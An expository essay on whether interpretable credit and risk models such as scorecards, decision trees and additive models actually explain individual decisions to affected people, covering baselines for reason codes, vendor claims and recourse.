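# Whether interpretable machine learning models explain individual decisions

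## Interpretable models and the questions people ask about a decision

When a bank refuses a loan, the applicant may ask why. The bank may have used a machine learning model, which is a formula or set of rules that a computer derived from the records of past borrowers. Many of these models combine their inputs in so many ways that nobody can follow them by reading, but some are short enough to fit on a page. An interpretable model, also called an inherently interpretable model, is one whose designers restricted its form so that a person can inspect how the inputs lead to the output. Researchers recommend such models, and companies sell them, on the grounds that the model is its own explanation and needs no separate one.

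A readable model may explain a decision, such as a refused loan or a benefit investigation, to a statistician without giving the person affected an explanation they can understand and use. In the United States, a creditor that turns down a consumer must by law send a notice with the "principal reasons". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) interprets the rules as requiring reasons that accurately reflect the basis of the model's decision.

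### Scorecards, trees, rule lists and additive models

A scorecard gives points for each characteristic and adds them up. A lender might give 30 points for a year without a late payment and 15 for five years in the same job, and lend to anyone who reaches 40. Lenders usually derive the points from logistic regression, a standard statistical method that weights each input and turns the weighted sum into a probability. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) notes that the American credit-scoring company FICO trains its models this way and gives interpretability as a reason. Newer algorithms choose the points directly. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes one that searches the whole numbers from −10 to 10 for a combination that fits the data well with few terms. The algorithm produced a five-line scorecard for the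 risk that a released prisoner will be arrested within three years.

A decision tree is a branching series of questions, where each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. For example, the first question might be whether an applicant's income is below 20,000. If it is, the next might be whether the applicant has missed a payment this year, and a yes leads to refusal.

A rule list is a sequence of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits a person determines the output. Rudin gives a complete example that an algorithm learned from Florida data. Its rules, in order, predict arrest within two years for males aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

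An additive model replaces the scorecard's fixed points with a learned curve for each input. To score a person, it adds up the values of the curves at that person's inputs. A curve for debt might stay flat up to a third of income and climb steeply after that. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an additive model that builds its curves from many very small decision trees and can add a few terms for pairs of inputs.

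Interpretable models are usually contrasted with black boxes, and Rudin separates two meanings of that term. Some models are too complicated for anyone to comprehend, while others are simple enough but their owners keep them secret. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, seems to be secret but not complicated. Rudin judges from its documentation that it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. Similarly, an applicant whose bank keeps its scorecard secret cannot read the model, even though it has a readable form.

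For complicated models, developers turn to post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model gives its output. A popular method, SHAP, splits a prediction into an amount for each input. Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021), in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, describe that amount as the average change in the prediction when the input's value is added to each possible combination of the others. A language model can also write an explanation in prose. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) prints one, a letter to an applicant in a German credit dataset. The letter gives a 70% risk against a 25% threshold and names the length of the loan as the strongest factor, at 48 months compared with an average of about 18 for approved applicants. It reads far more like an answer to "why?" than a table of points does, but it may not match the model's calculation.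 Doubt about that match is a main reason Rudin prefers models that need no separate explanation.

### Definitions of interpretability

Rudin argues that interpretability is domain-specific and that no all-purpose definition can exist. In her account, designers usually constrain the form of an interpretable model so that it is useful to someone or obeys what experts know about the field. For example, a lender might require that predicted risk never falls as missed payments rise. For ordinary tables of data, designers favour short models, because people can handle only about five to nine things at once.

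Lipton found that the word had "no formal technical meaning" and that writers used it for several different things. One is simulatability, which means a person can work through the whole model in their head, from the inputs through every calculation, in a reasonable time. Another is decomposability, which means every input, weight and calculation has a plain meaning. A third is algorithmic transparency, which means a person understands the training algorithm well enough to prove, for example, that it will settle on a single solution.

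A person can easily have one of these abilities without the others. Anyone can understand each line of a 400-line scorecard, but nobody will work out the total in their head. Lipton therefore denies that linear models, rule systems and trees are inherently interpretable, and suggests that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Parts that are easy to understand can also mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. An applicant can likewise misread the points deducted for some characteristic, because the deduction depends on what else is on the scorecard. The training algorithm's mathematical properties matter to the people who build the model but are of little obvious use to someone it has rejected.

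Researchers still disagree about what makes a model interpretable. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) says the field lacks an agreed definition and proposes that a model is interpretable to a user if the user, given the same inputs in familiar terms, reasons to the same result. By that definition, any function is interpretable to somebody in principle, and interpretability comes in degrees. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), by a larger team that included four of the same five researchers, still calls the formal conditions for interpretability an open question. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) instead emphasizes understanding a model's inner workings, and counts documentation and access to the code as part of that.

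One condition in *The Standard Interpretable Model* is that a word must mean the same thing in the model as it does to the user. This condition deserves more attention in lending than it gets. Credit analysts call a credit account a "trade", so a rule about "bad past trades" is clear to them but may suggest something different to a borrower.

### What an applicant may be asking

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. Miller concludes that everyday explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they leave the alternative unsaid. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning.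 A refused borrower may likewise be asking why the bank refused them rather than approving them, why it refused them but approved a colleague, or why it refused them this year but approved them last year. A published scorecard contains the material to answer all three questions, but somebody has to choose the comparison and calculate the difference in points.

Everyday explanations are also selective. People rarely want every cause of an event; they expect one or two, and their biases influence which ones they pick. Miller therefore distinguishes presenting the causes of an output from explaining it, and thinks it unreasonable to expect lay people to interpret a causal chain for most AI models. This counts against the idea that a model can be its own explanation. A list of three rules may well be short enough to be an exception, but a scorecard with thirty lines probably isn't. Miller's evidence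 comes mostly from people explaining everyday events and behaviour, so applying it to letters from a bank is an inference. Some philosophers whom Miller cites also deny that every why-question implies a contrast, since people sometimes just want to know how something came about.

The single word "why" can thus cover at least five questions:

- Which facts about me counted?
- Why this outcome and not the other one?
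- What would change it?
- Are the data about me right?
- Is the rule justified?

A lending rule that Rudin uses as an example shows that the answers to different questions about a decision can differ widely. The lender refuses anyone who has a short credit history and a bad past account, or who has at least four bad past accounts, or who has a recent missed payment and a high share of accounts with missed payments. Rudin observes that if an applicant meets the third condition, the lender can show her only that one, because it is enough for a refusal whatever else her file contains. She then learns which facts counted, a set that the technical literature calls a sufficient reason.

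But suppose she also has four bad accounts. She waits until the missed payment is no longer recent and applies again, and the bank refuses her under a clause it never mentioned. The first explanation was true but useless as advice, because whether a change will help depends on the clauses she did not see. She can therefore know exactly which facts sufficed for the refusal and still not know whether she has recourse, meaning a change she could make that would alter the outcome.

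Recourse is a further difficulty because several changes may each be enough to get a loan, such as paying off $5,000 of debt while increasing savings by half, or finding a job that pays $500 more a week. Only the applicant can judge which is easier, and Rudin points out that the applicant may be wrong. Rudin raises this against explanations of black boxes, but it also applies to interpretable models, since a bank learns no more about an applicant's job prospects by using a scorecard instead of a neural network.

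Reading the rule does not show whether the missed payment on file really happened. Short models have a modest advantage here because they need fewer entries. COMPAS needs more than 130, and Rudin calculates that if one entry in a hundred had a typing error, more than half of all forms would contain a mistake. At the same rate, about 5% of forms with five entries would contain one, and the applicant would have only five things to check.

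Justification is the hardest of the five to get from the model itself. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a scorecard for predicting parole violations that gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". A prisoner could have read it, seen exactly which facts counted, and still had good reason to object. The German letter tells the applicant that a credit history labelled "critical" worked in his or her favour, because over 40% of approved borrowers had the same label. That is a correlation, and Miller reports that people find statistical generalisations unsatisfying unless they come with a cause. Lipton adds that anyone who wants to contest a decision needs an explanation based on claims that could turn out to be false, and a way to get the decision changed if they are.

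The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, makes similar distinctions. Its *What goes into an explanation?* lists six types of explanation, with separate types for the reasons for a decision, the data behind it and the fairness of the person's treatment.

### The model, the score and the decision

Specialists call an account of a whole model a global explanation and an account of one output a local explanation. Carrillo and colleagues write that "if we can interpret a model globally, we can explain a single prediction." Schwalbe and Finzel are a little more careful. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), they write that interpretable models need no additional method unless their structure is too complex for the person trying to understand them.

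A model that is too large to understand as a whole can still allow short explanations of individual decisions. A decision tree can have thousands of branches, but if each applicant passes through only six of them, the bank can explain each decision briefly. By contrast, an additive model's curves may all fit on one page, but every curve contributes to every applicant's total. With twenty inputs, the applicant gets twenty contributions, and someone must still choose which to call the principal reasons.

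A decision also depends on the threshold applied to a model's score. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) uses a lending example in its user study, in which a model computes a creditworthiness score from 0 to 100 and a separate rule approves everyone at 50 or above. An applicant who scores 49 can learn where each point came from and still not know why the threshold is 50. The lender chose that threshold and could change it without changing the model. In the German example, a more lenient lender might have accepted a 70% risk on the same calculation, though that seems unlikely.

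Decisions can also depend on factors that the score leaves out. COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to combine the score with the charge themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know this. A lender may use a score to set the interest rate or the size of a loan, as well as to refuse one. In these cases, even a perfect explanation of the score explains only part of the decision.

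### Affected persons, operators and developers

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) argues that it is better to ask to whom a system is interpretable than whether it is interpretable. In its loan example, the developers want to understand the system in order to improve it. The operators are the bank's customer-facing staff, who enter the data and pass on the result, often under a policy set by more senior colleagues. The affected person wants to know the reasons for the decision, either out of curiosity or in order to challenge or change it.

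*An Ontology-Enabled Approach For User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (2024) describes a credit-approval example in which data scientists get the rules, loan officers get typical past customers for comparison, and customers get the factors that would alter their result if changed. An interpretable model gives all three groups the rules, which in this example go only to the data scientists.

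The groups' interests can also conflict. Tomsett and colleagues mention that lenders worry applicants who understand a system will game it. Lipton gives the example of a borrower who improves a debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits without changing their spending. Rudin replies that a model open to such tricks was badly designed, since applicants should have to become better credit risks to raise their scores. Either way, a lender has a motive to tell applicants less than it tells its own staff.

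*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) argues that sorting people by role confuses what they know with what they need, and that ranking them from novice to expert ignores what they know from experience. A job-seeker, for example, may know nothing about regression but a lot about how an employment office treats people over fifty.

Evidence on what lay people ask supports this. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, let 24 people with little or no experience of AI ask questions about one of two systems before voting on whether to adopt it. Half considered an Austrian system, never put into live use, that used logistic regression to predict job-seekers' chances. Participants asked about inputs and accuracy, but also what the system was for, who was responsible for it and how someone might misuse it. The researchers compared these questions with an earlier collection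 from AI developers and designers, which included none of the questions about the system's purpose, context or use, or about whether the data were correct. However, the participants were voting on a policy, not facing a refusal of their own, so they probably asked more about the system and less about individual decisions.

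## What developers and sellers promise organisations

Organisations adopt interpretable models partly because researchers and software companies tell them that these models explain their decisions more faithfully than explanations added to black boxes, and are usually no less accurate. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made a much-cited version of this argument in the 2018 paper that describes the rule list and five-line scorecard for predicting arrests.

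### Rudin's argument against post-hoc explanations

A post-hoc explanation of a complicated model is often a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin argues that the imitation must be wrong for some applicants, because if it matched the original for every possible applicant, a bank could discard the original and make its decisions with the explanation. If the two agree 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and someone who sees only an explanation can't tell whether it is one of them.

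A model that reproduces another model's outputs can still misdescribe how the original reached them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores that COMPAS gives defendants. The simple model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on it too. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal record. If so, telling a defendant "the tool rated you high-risk because you are black" would misdescribe the calculation, even though that account predicts the scores fairly well. Rudin would call such accounts "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

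Interpretable models, she writes, "provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model actually computes." This claim is about whether the explanations are true, not whether a borrower would understand them, and the paper reports no test with borrowers or defendants.

### The cost in accuracy

A clear explanation of a mistake does little for a borrower whom a bank wrongly refuses, so the argument for interpretable models depends on their being about as accurate as the alternatives. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, but her 2018 claim mainly concerns tables of meaningful characteristics, such as ages, debts and missed payments. She says complex and simple methods often show no significant difference on such data once analysts have prepared it well. She accepts that deep learning has a large advantage over older methods in recognising images,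 though she thinks designers can build some interpretability into it. She also accepts that interpretable models can take more expertise and computing time to build.

Rudin's own cases support the narrower claim. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came when engineers could read the models and correct the data. In Florida, her three-rule list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. In 2018, FICO ran a competition to predict loan defaults and explain the predictions. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes the entry from Rudin's team, an additive model with 23 inputs that matched the accuracy of the other methods they tried, including neural networks.

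Rudin explains such results with the Rashomon set, the set of all models that predict a given dataset about equally well. If the set is large, it probably includes a simple model. In 2018 she offered this as a theory that still needed work. In AIhub's interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), she says that she and her collaborators have since proved, under very general conditions, that simple models perform as well as complex ones when the data are noisy. Lending data are noisy because two borrowers with identical files can behave differently. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a professional society's report of a talk by Rudin, explains why: noise makes complex models generalise poorly, so analysts simplify, and a larger share of the simpler models perform well.

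FICO's *Combining Machine Learning with Credit Risk Scorecards* describes how the company built a model from many decision trees and found that its scorecard was "losing a significant amount of predictive power". FICO then tried to narrow the gap between the two. Elsewhere it describes a way to do this, in which analysts first fit an unrestricted model and then convert it to a scorecard "at minimal loss of information".

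This is compatible with Rudin's view that earlier researchers blamed simple models for the faults of the algorithms that fitted them, but it still means that a lender can lose accuracy by using an ordinary scorecard. Her remark in another interview, Gulan's *Opening the Black Box* (2026), that there is "no evidence for a tradeoff in high-stakes settings" therefore goes too far. Better predictions can also be worth a lot of money. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites a 12.4% to 17% reduction in the capital that regulators require banks to hold. Yet it also reports that logistic regression and similar models still dominate default prediction, mainly because people can interpret them.

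Equally accurate models in the Rashomon set can disagree about the same person, and Rudin told AIhub that a variable can be important in one good model and unimportant in another. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan because of the age of their oldest account. The bank's explanation may be exact, but the applicant might still have got the loan under another model that predicts defaults just as well. Rudin regards the abundance of good models as an advantage because experts can choose the one they find easiest to interpret, but the applicant has no say in that choice.

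### Experts and affected persons in Rudin's work

Rudin's evidence that people can use readable models comes mostly from experts. In a written statement published by US Senator Chuck Schumer's office, Rudin describes a scorecard for the risk of seizures in critically ill patients, and argues that hospitals could adopt it only "because humans can understand it". Its users are neurologists, who award the points after reading measurements of the patient's brain. The engineers in New York likewise knew what a plausible repair looked like. A loan applicant usually has neither such knowledge nor the power to correct the model.

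Her claims about the people affected by decisions are mostly about mistakes. She told Gulan that after a loan denial "you might realize it used incorrect data from your account", which someone could then correct. That seems right if the applicant can see the data, but a bank can withhold it whatever kind of model it uses. She also said that "People trust what they understand", but we can't infer from this whether applicants understand scorecards.

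Chen and colleagues complain that a lender can refuse someone for "too many accounts open" while approving another person with just as many, and conclude that consumers would benefit from models that are interpretable as a whole. But the same thing can happen with an additive model like theirs, because two applicants may lose the same points for their open accounts and one may make up the loss on other factors. They also concede that creating such a model is "not usually desirable from a business perspective".

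Although the team's model was readable, they added shorter explanations of individual predictions. For one applicant with a 95.2% predicted risk of default, they listed the four factors that contributed most. Two of these were an average account age of 48 months or less and an average account age of 69 months or less. The first implies the second, so the applicant learns only three things from the list.

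For another applicant, they produced this rule: the model predicts high risk for all 700 people in the data whose external risk estimate is 63 or less and whose revolving-credit burden is 73 or more. The team calls this a summary because it describes a pattern in the model's outputs and leaves out the calculation. The rule covers past cases, so it does not guarantee the same output for the next applicant who meets both conditions.

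By 2024 Rudin's group had moved further from the idea that a readable model is enough for the individual. In *Improving Decision Sparsity*, Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024) write that individuals "often do not even have access to" the whole model and care more about the information critical to their own decision. They build on a measure from *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024). It counts how many of a person's characteristics would have to change to typical values to reverse the output. If an applicant's lack of any credit history outweighs everything in their favour, the count is one. The researchers found that the count is naturally low in most common types of model, including complicated ones.

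This weakens the case that an affected person needs an interpretable model, since a complicated model can also produce a short, true statement about that person. It also seems to conflict with Rudin's earlier claim that explanations of black boxes must be wrong. The two are probably compatible, because the earlier argument was about imitations of a whole model. Anyone with access to a model can check a statement about one applicant by changing that applicant's entries and running the model again.

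A short, true statement may still be silly. *Improving Decision Sparsity* gives the example of a 21-year-old who learns that the decision would have been different with a credit history of 15 years instead of three. A 15-year history would have had to begin when the applicant was six.

### What the sellers offer for one outcome

Rudin told AIhub that interpretable models "are harder to sell". A customer who can read a model can copy it, and she argued in 2018 that companies that charge for each prediction could lose their profits. Some firms avoid this by selling software that builds the models, while credit-scoring companies sell the scores.

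Interpretable AI, which the MIT professor Dimitris Bertsimas founded with two former MIT doctoral students, sells software for fitting decision trees. *Develop More Accurate Machine Learning Models with MIP* (Bertsimas and Zhuo, 2020), by two of the founders, presents the software to potential users. Microsoft gives away InterpretML, a software library that includes the EBM, the type of additive model that Amsterdam later chose for screening welfare applications. FICO and its competitor Equifax supply lenders with scores and reason codes, which are short standard statements of the factors that lowered a person's score. Equifax advertises its approach in *comparing scores and reason codes in credit scoring systems*. Literal Labs, a newer company, sells software that learns logical rules and runs them on small devices. It promotes the software on its page *Explainable AI*, last updated in May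 2026.

| Provider | Audience | What comes with one outcome | Provider's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertsimas and Zhuo (Interpretable AI) | Business leaders and analysts | The person's path through a tree | "self-explanatory model" |
| InterpretML (Microsoft) | Developers | A contribution from each input | "reasons behind individual predictions" |
| FICO | Lenders | Reason codes | "explainable reason codes to share with consumers" |
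| Equifax | Lenders | Reason codes | "right for every consumer, every time" |
| Literal Labs | Engineers and compliance staff | The rules that applied | "every decision is traceable to a logical rule" |

Developers and sellers of interpretable models promise organisations up to three things: that the organisation can inspect the model, that the model will help satisfy regulators, and that the affected person will understand the decision.

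### The promise of inspection

The promise that organisations can inspect a model has the best support, because a company can print the model. Bertsimas and Zhuo show a complete tree for predicting loan defaults, with 23 splits and 24 end points, and write that "We can follow each path and describe exactly why a decision is made." A patient analyst could do this. The tree first divides applicants by whether their "ExternalRiskEstimate" is below 75.5. Judging by its name, this is a risk score from another source, so the first step on the path would tell an applicant only whether that score was below 75.5. Researchers have since tested how many of the conditions on such paths are necessary.

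A simpler example in the same slides is a 30-year-old diabetic man with low albumin, a blood protein. The tree puts his risk of death at 26%, and the stated reason is that he is over 25 and male. This accurately describes the toy model, but it doesn't mention his diabetes, and the patient would surely want to know how that affects his risk.

Literal Labs gives a rule for factory equipment that counts towards an alarm when vibration is high in a certain frequency band, the temperature is elevated and the vibration has recently become more variable. The company says the rule is something "an engineer can read, evaluate, and act on", which is plausible. But each rule only counts as a vote for an outcome. If a lender used such a system, a rejected applicant might need the number of votes on each side as well as the rules that applied.

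Sellers usually add that making a model inspectable does not reduce its accuracy, but their evidence for this is weaker. Bertsimas and Zhuo say their loan tree has "comparable performance to XGBoost", a popular method that combines many trees, but give no figure for either. Their chart covering 60 datasets compares their trees with CART, a tree-building algorithm from 1984. An MIT alumni article reports an advantage over CART of 1.2 to 7 percent. Rudin, who develops rival algorithms, says that reported results from 2017 often showed CART doing as well or better.

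ExplainedAI, a rule-learning service at Tampere University in Finland, publishes a comparison with XGBoost. Its three rules flag employees who are likely to leave a company, such as those who work overtime in entry-level jobs. The rules score 46.7% on F1, a measure that combines the share of leavers caught with the share of flags that are correct, while XGBoost scores 45.1%. The rules catch two thirds of the leavers and XGBoost catches one third. These figures imply that about 36% of the employees flagged by the rules leave, compared with roughly 70% of those flagged by XGBoost. A manager might reasonably prefer the rules because they catch more leavers, but an employee wrongly suspected of planning to leave might not agree.

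### The promise of satisfying regulators

Interpretable AI's sales presentation *Turn Data into Trusted Action* (2020) cites a "right to explanation" in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and quotes a business that wants to understand a decision "so that we can stand behind it". Literal Labs opens its page with "Regulators demand it. Engineers need it." It offers "a cleaner compliance position" than a black box with post-hoc explanations, reasoning that regulators want to know why a model made a specific decision and that a rule from the model answers that exactly.

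This is an inference that an explanation meets legal requirements because it is faithful to the model. Literal Labs says that case law has not yet precisely defined the "meaningful" explanation that it thinks the GDPR requires, although the EU's highest court had ruled on the subject in 2025. Neither company cites a case in which a court or regulator accepted an explanation because the model was interpretable. InterpretML's developers make a more modest claim, listing "Does my model satisfy legal requirements?" among the questions their library helps with and leaving the answer to the user.

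FICO offers something more concrete. American lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit, and FICO supplies codes for those reasons. The company also uses the European judgment to promote its software. In *CJEU Ruling Highlights the Need for Explainability in Analytics*, it says the decision affects organisations that put trade secrets ahead of transparency, and recommends its own software, which supports neural networks as well as scorecards. Reason codes may well help lenders meet their duties, but by FICO's own account they do not require a model that anyone can read.

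### The promise that the affected person will understand

FICO comes closest to making this promise when it criticises its large model of many trees. With such a model, the company writes, "you can't tell a borrower, a regulator or even a risk analyst why" someone got a particular score. FICO treats the three audiences as having the same problem, which a scorecard solves. But a risk analyst can read the scorecard, while a borrower typically gets a few codes from the lender. FICO (2025) publishes the list of codes and statements for companies that have signed an agreement to use its scores, and marks it "Proprietary and Confidential".

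Equifax promises that NeuroDecision, a neural network with restrictions on its form, provides "logical and actionable reason codes" that explain why a lender denied someone credit. If a neural network can give consumers the same kind of statement as a scorecard, that statement is a weak reason to choose the scorecard. By calling the codes "actionable", Equifax also promises more than true reasons, since an applicant needs to know which changes would be large enough to reverse the decision.

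Other material mentions affected people mainly as a reason to buy. A shorter version of Interpretable AI's presentation includes the example of a student rejected by a university, and the question of whether "an algorithm made the decision" is an adequate response. The next slides list the company's software modules and its customers' uses, such as malware detection and risk scoring for banks, but not what the student should be told instead. Literal Labs includes affected people in its definition of explainable AI, but the only rule it shows is the one for engineers. InterpretML's list of uses is written from the developer's point of view, with questions such as "Why did my model make this mistake?" A borrower who was refused a loan might ask the same question about the bank's model, but would need the bank's help to answer it.

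Neither Interpretable AI nor Literal Labs reports testing what people understood when shown the path or rule that described them. Since March 2026, the German credit bureau SCHUFA has offered a score directly to consumers and says they can understand it.

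## Reasons calculated from a model for one person

Someone has to calculate the reason codes for a scorecard, and the calculation involves choices that the scorecard leaves open. Suppose a bank uses a scorecard with four items and lends to anyone who scores at least 400. It refuses an applicant because she scores 360.

| Item | Her points | Maximum | Average applicant | Her shortfall from maximum | Her shortfall from average |
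|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 150 | 200 | 140 | 50 | −10 |
| Age of oldest account | 60 | 150 | 90 | 90 | 30 |
| Recent credit enquiries | 40 | 100 | 85 | 60 | 45 |
| Use of existing credit | 110 | 150 | 100 | 40 | −10 |
| Total | 360 | 600 | 415 | 240 | 55 |

### The choice of baseline

To name the main reason, the bank has to compare her points with a baseline, a set of points it treats as ideal or normal. If the baseline is the maximum, the main reason is the age of her oldest account, where she lost 90 points. If the baseline is the average applicant, the main reason is recent enquiries, where she is 45 points behind. Payment history and use of credit are then no longer reasons, because she scores above average on both.

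Both answers are true. The scorecard determines her points, her total and the refusal, but the bank's staff choose the baseline, and they could change it without altering anyone's score.

The standard file format for scorecards shows this separation. The Data Mining Group (DMG), an industry consortium, maintains the format so that one program can run a model built by another. DMG's *PMML 4.3* requires a designer who wants reason codes to enter a baseline alongside the points, either for the whole scorecard or for each item. The designer can label the baseline as the maximum, minimum, mean, neutral or "other", and "other" is the default. Baselines can differ in kind within one scorecard. In DMG's sample, the baselines for age and department equal the maximum points for those items, while the baseline for income is far below its maximum.

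American lenders must by law give reasons, but they have considerable freedom in choosing them. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rules, describes two acceptable methods. A lender can compare the applicant with the average for people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. Lenders may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results. The comment adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

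These two methods can give different main reasons. Suppose that people who scored between 400 and 410 at the invented bank averaged 130 points for payment history, 110 for account age, 75 for enquiries and 90 for use of credit. Compared with them, the applicant is 50 points behind on account age and 35 behind on enquiries, so account age is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, the main reason is enquiries. The bank could name either one first and still follow the official guidance.

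*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that it is unclear whether lenders use these methods at all. FICO seems to measure from near the maximum. *What Are Credit Score Reason Codes?*, on FICO's consumer website myFICO, explains that people with scores in the high 700s or 800s still receive negative codes, generally because they fall just short of full points on some characteristic. A code therefore doesn't mean that the person did badly on that item. The invented applicant has a better payment history than average, but a bank that measured from the maximum would still list it as her third reason.

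Shanklin and colleagues argue for a baseline close to the pass mark. The notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the applicant and help her see where she fell short, and few refused applicants want to know why they didn't get a perfect score. With a very strong baseline, most of the explanation can also be about the difference between a bare pass and an excellent file, as a worked example from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo shows. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) compares a declined applicant, whose predicted risk of default is 29.4% against a cut-off of 25%, with an approved applicant whose risk is 1.6%. It attributes about 60% of the difference to the age of the declined applicant's credit and 31% to enquiries. But on the logarithmic scale that the method uses, only about 7% of the distance between the two people lies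 between the declined applicant and the cut-off. The rest lies between the cut-off and the approved applicant. The method would also work with a baseline nearer the cut-off.

Even when the baseline is made up of people near the pass mark, someone has to choose which people to include. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit records and fitted a model made of many decision trees. They explained each refusal by comparing the applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed, chosen either at random or for being the most similar to the applicant according to the model. Switching between the two methods changed the leading reason in 32% of refusals.

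One of Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated applicants had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of her available card credit. When she was compared with a randomly drawn group, her missed payments were the main reason. Her card use did not count against her because that group also used 53% on average. Everyone in the group of similar applicants had missed payments too, so hers were less unusual. That group used only 27% of its credit, so her card use became the main reason. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was so large. Their model was also a black box, but the same effect can occur in a simple model, since the main reason changed in the same way on the four-item scorecard.

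### Grouping and shared effects

Before ranking the reasons, a lender also has to decide what counts as one reason. DMG's procedure lets several items share a reason code and adds up their shortfalls before ranking the codes. If the invented bank gave enquiries and use of credit a single code for "demand for credit", their shortfalls from the maximum would total 100 points, putting that code ahead of account age, at 90. Conversely, myFICO warns that one missed payment can produce separate codes for how recent it was, how serious it was and how many accounts it affected, which an applicant might mistake for three problems.

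Once the bank has settled the baseline and the grouping, it has nothing further to decide when calculating reasons from a plain scorecard. The score is a sum in which the points for one item never depend on another, so subtraction gives the size of each reason. This is an advantage over more complicated models, such as an EBM with terms for pairs of inputs, where somebody must decide how to divide a joint effect.

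Shanklin and colleagues give an example of how the division can mislead. A short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 units of risk, but neither adds anything without the other. Missed payments add 3 units and enquiries add 2.5. The Wells Fargo method splits the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2 units, so a letter with room for two reasons lists missed payments and enquiries. If the entry for use of credit was wrong, correcting it would remove all 4 units, more than correcting either listed item, but the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

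The alternative of crediting each item with the full reduction in penalty from removing it fails in other cases. If either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty, removing only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would count as a reason.

### What the applicant could change

The applicant needs 40 more points, and she could gain them on any one of the four items. She could gain up to 50 on payment history, 90 on account age, 60 on enquiries and 40 on use of credit. Account age can rise only if she waits. Her points for use of credit are the closest to the maximum and no lower than average, but she would get the loan if she paid off enough debt to earn full points for it. Ranking the reasons by shortfall is therefore a poor guide to what she should do.

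*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) treats recourse as a separate question from explanation. Recourse here means that a person can change the model's decision by changing inputs they can act on, such as income but not age. The method is for linear models, such as logistic regression. Let x be the person's file, w the model's weights and a the change to the file. The method finds the change with the lowest cost(a) for which w·(x + a) ≥ 0, meaning that the model would approve the changed file. It considers only changes that are possible for that person, so it won't suggest going from five credit cards to half a card. Repeating the search can produce a list of changes that would each lead to approval. If the search finds none, that proves none exists among the changes it allows.

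A readable model can leave someone with no recourse. Ustun and colleagues show that a linear model offers everyone a route to approval if people can change all its inputs and it doesn't give everybody the same outcome. If one input is fixed and the others have limits, some people may have no such route. The invented applicant cannot make her oldest account any older today, so the highest total she can reach is 60 + 200 + 100 + 150 = 510. With a pass mark of 520, nothing she did today would get her the loan. She could work this out herself from a copy of the scorecard, which Ustun and colleagues count as an advantage of simple models.

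Another test of the method used real data from 30,000 credit card customers. Some models left people with no route to approval because one input recorded whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan, and nobody can undo a past default. A lender could record recent defaults instead, so that the barrier would disappear with time.

Another experiment concerned people under 35, whom credit datasets often underrepresent. Ustun and colleagues fitted two equally readable logistic regressions, one to 112,500 people of all ages and the other to the same data without the under-35s, and set both to approve 10% of people. They measured the difficulty of getting approved by how many percentiles a person would have to move on the input that had to change most. The median young adult would have to move 14 percentiles under the first model and 66 under the second.

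A list of changes can still be bad advice. Barocas and colleagues identify several assumptions behind such lists. The most basic is that a change in an input corresponds to something a person can do. They imagine a lender that considers income and length of employment. It tells an applicant to earn more, so he moves to a better-paid job, but this resets his length of employment and the lender refuses him again. If he had stayed and waited for a raise, he would have needed a smaller increase than the lender stated, because his length of employment would also have grown. The same could happen at the invented bank. If the applicant takes out a new card to reduce the share of her credit that she uses, applying for it adds an enquiry.

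The advice also depends on a common scale for how difficult each change is. Scorecard points don't measure difficulty, since paying off a card and waiting four years can both earn 40 points. Ustun and colleagues use percentiles and assume by default that a one-percentile change is equally hard for every input, though an expert can adjust this. Barocas and colleagues doubt that population data can supply such a scale, since someone who needs credit this month might change jobs, while someone who can wait six months might prefer to do nothing.

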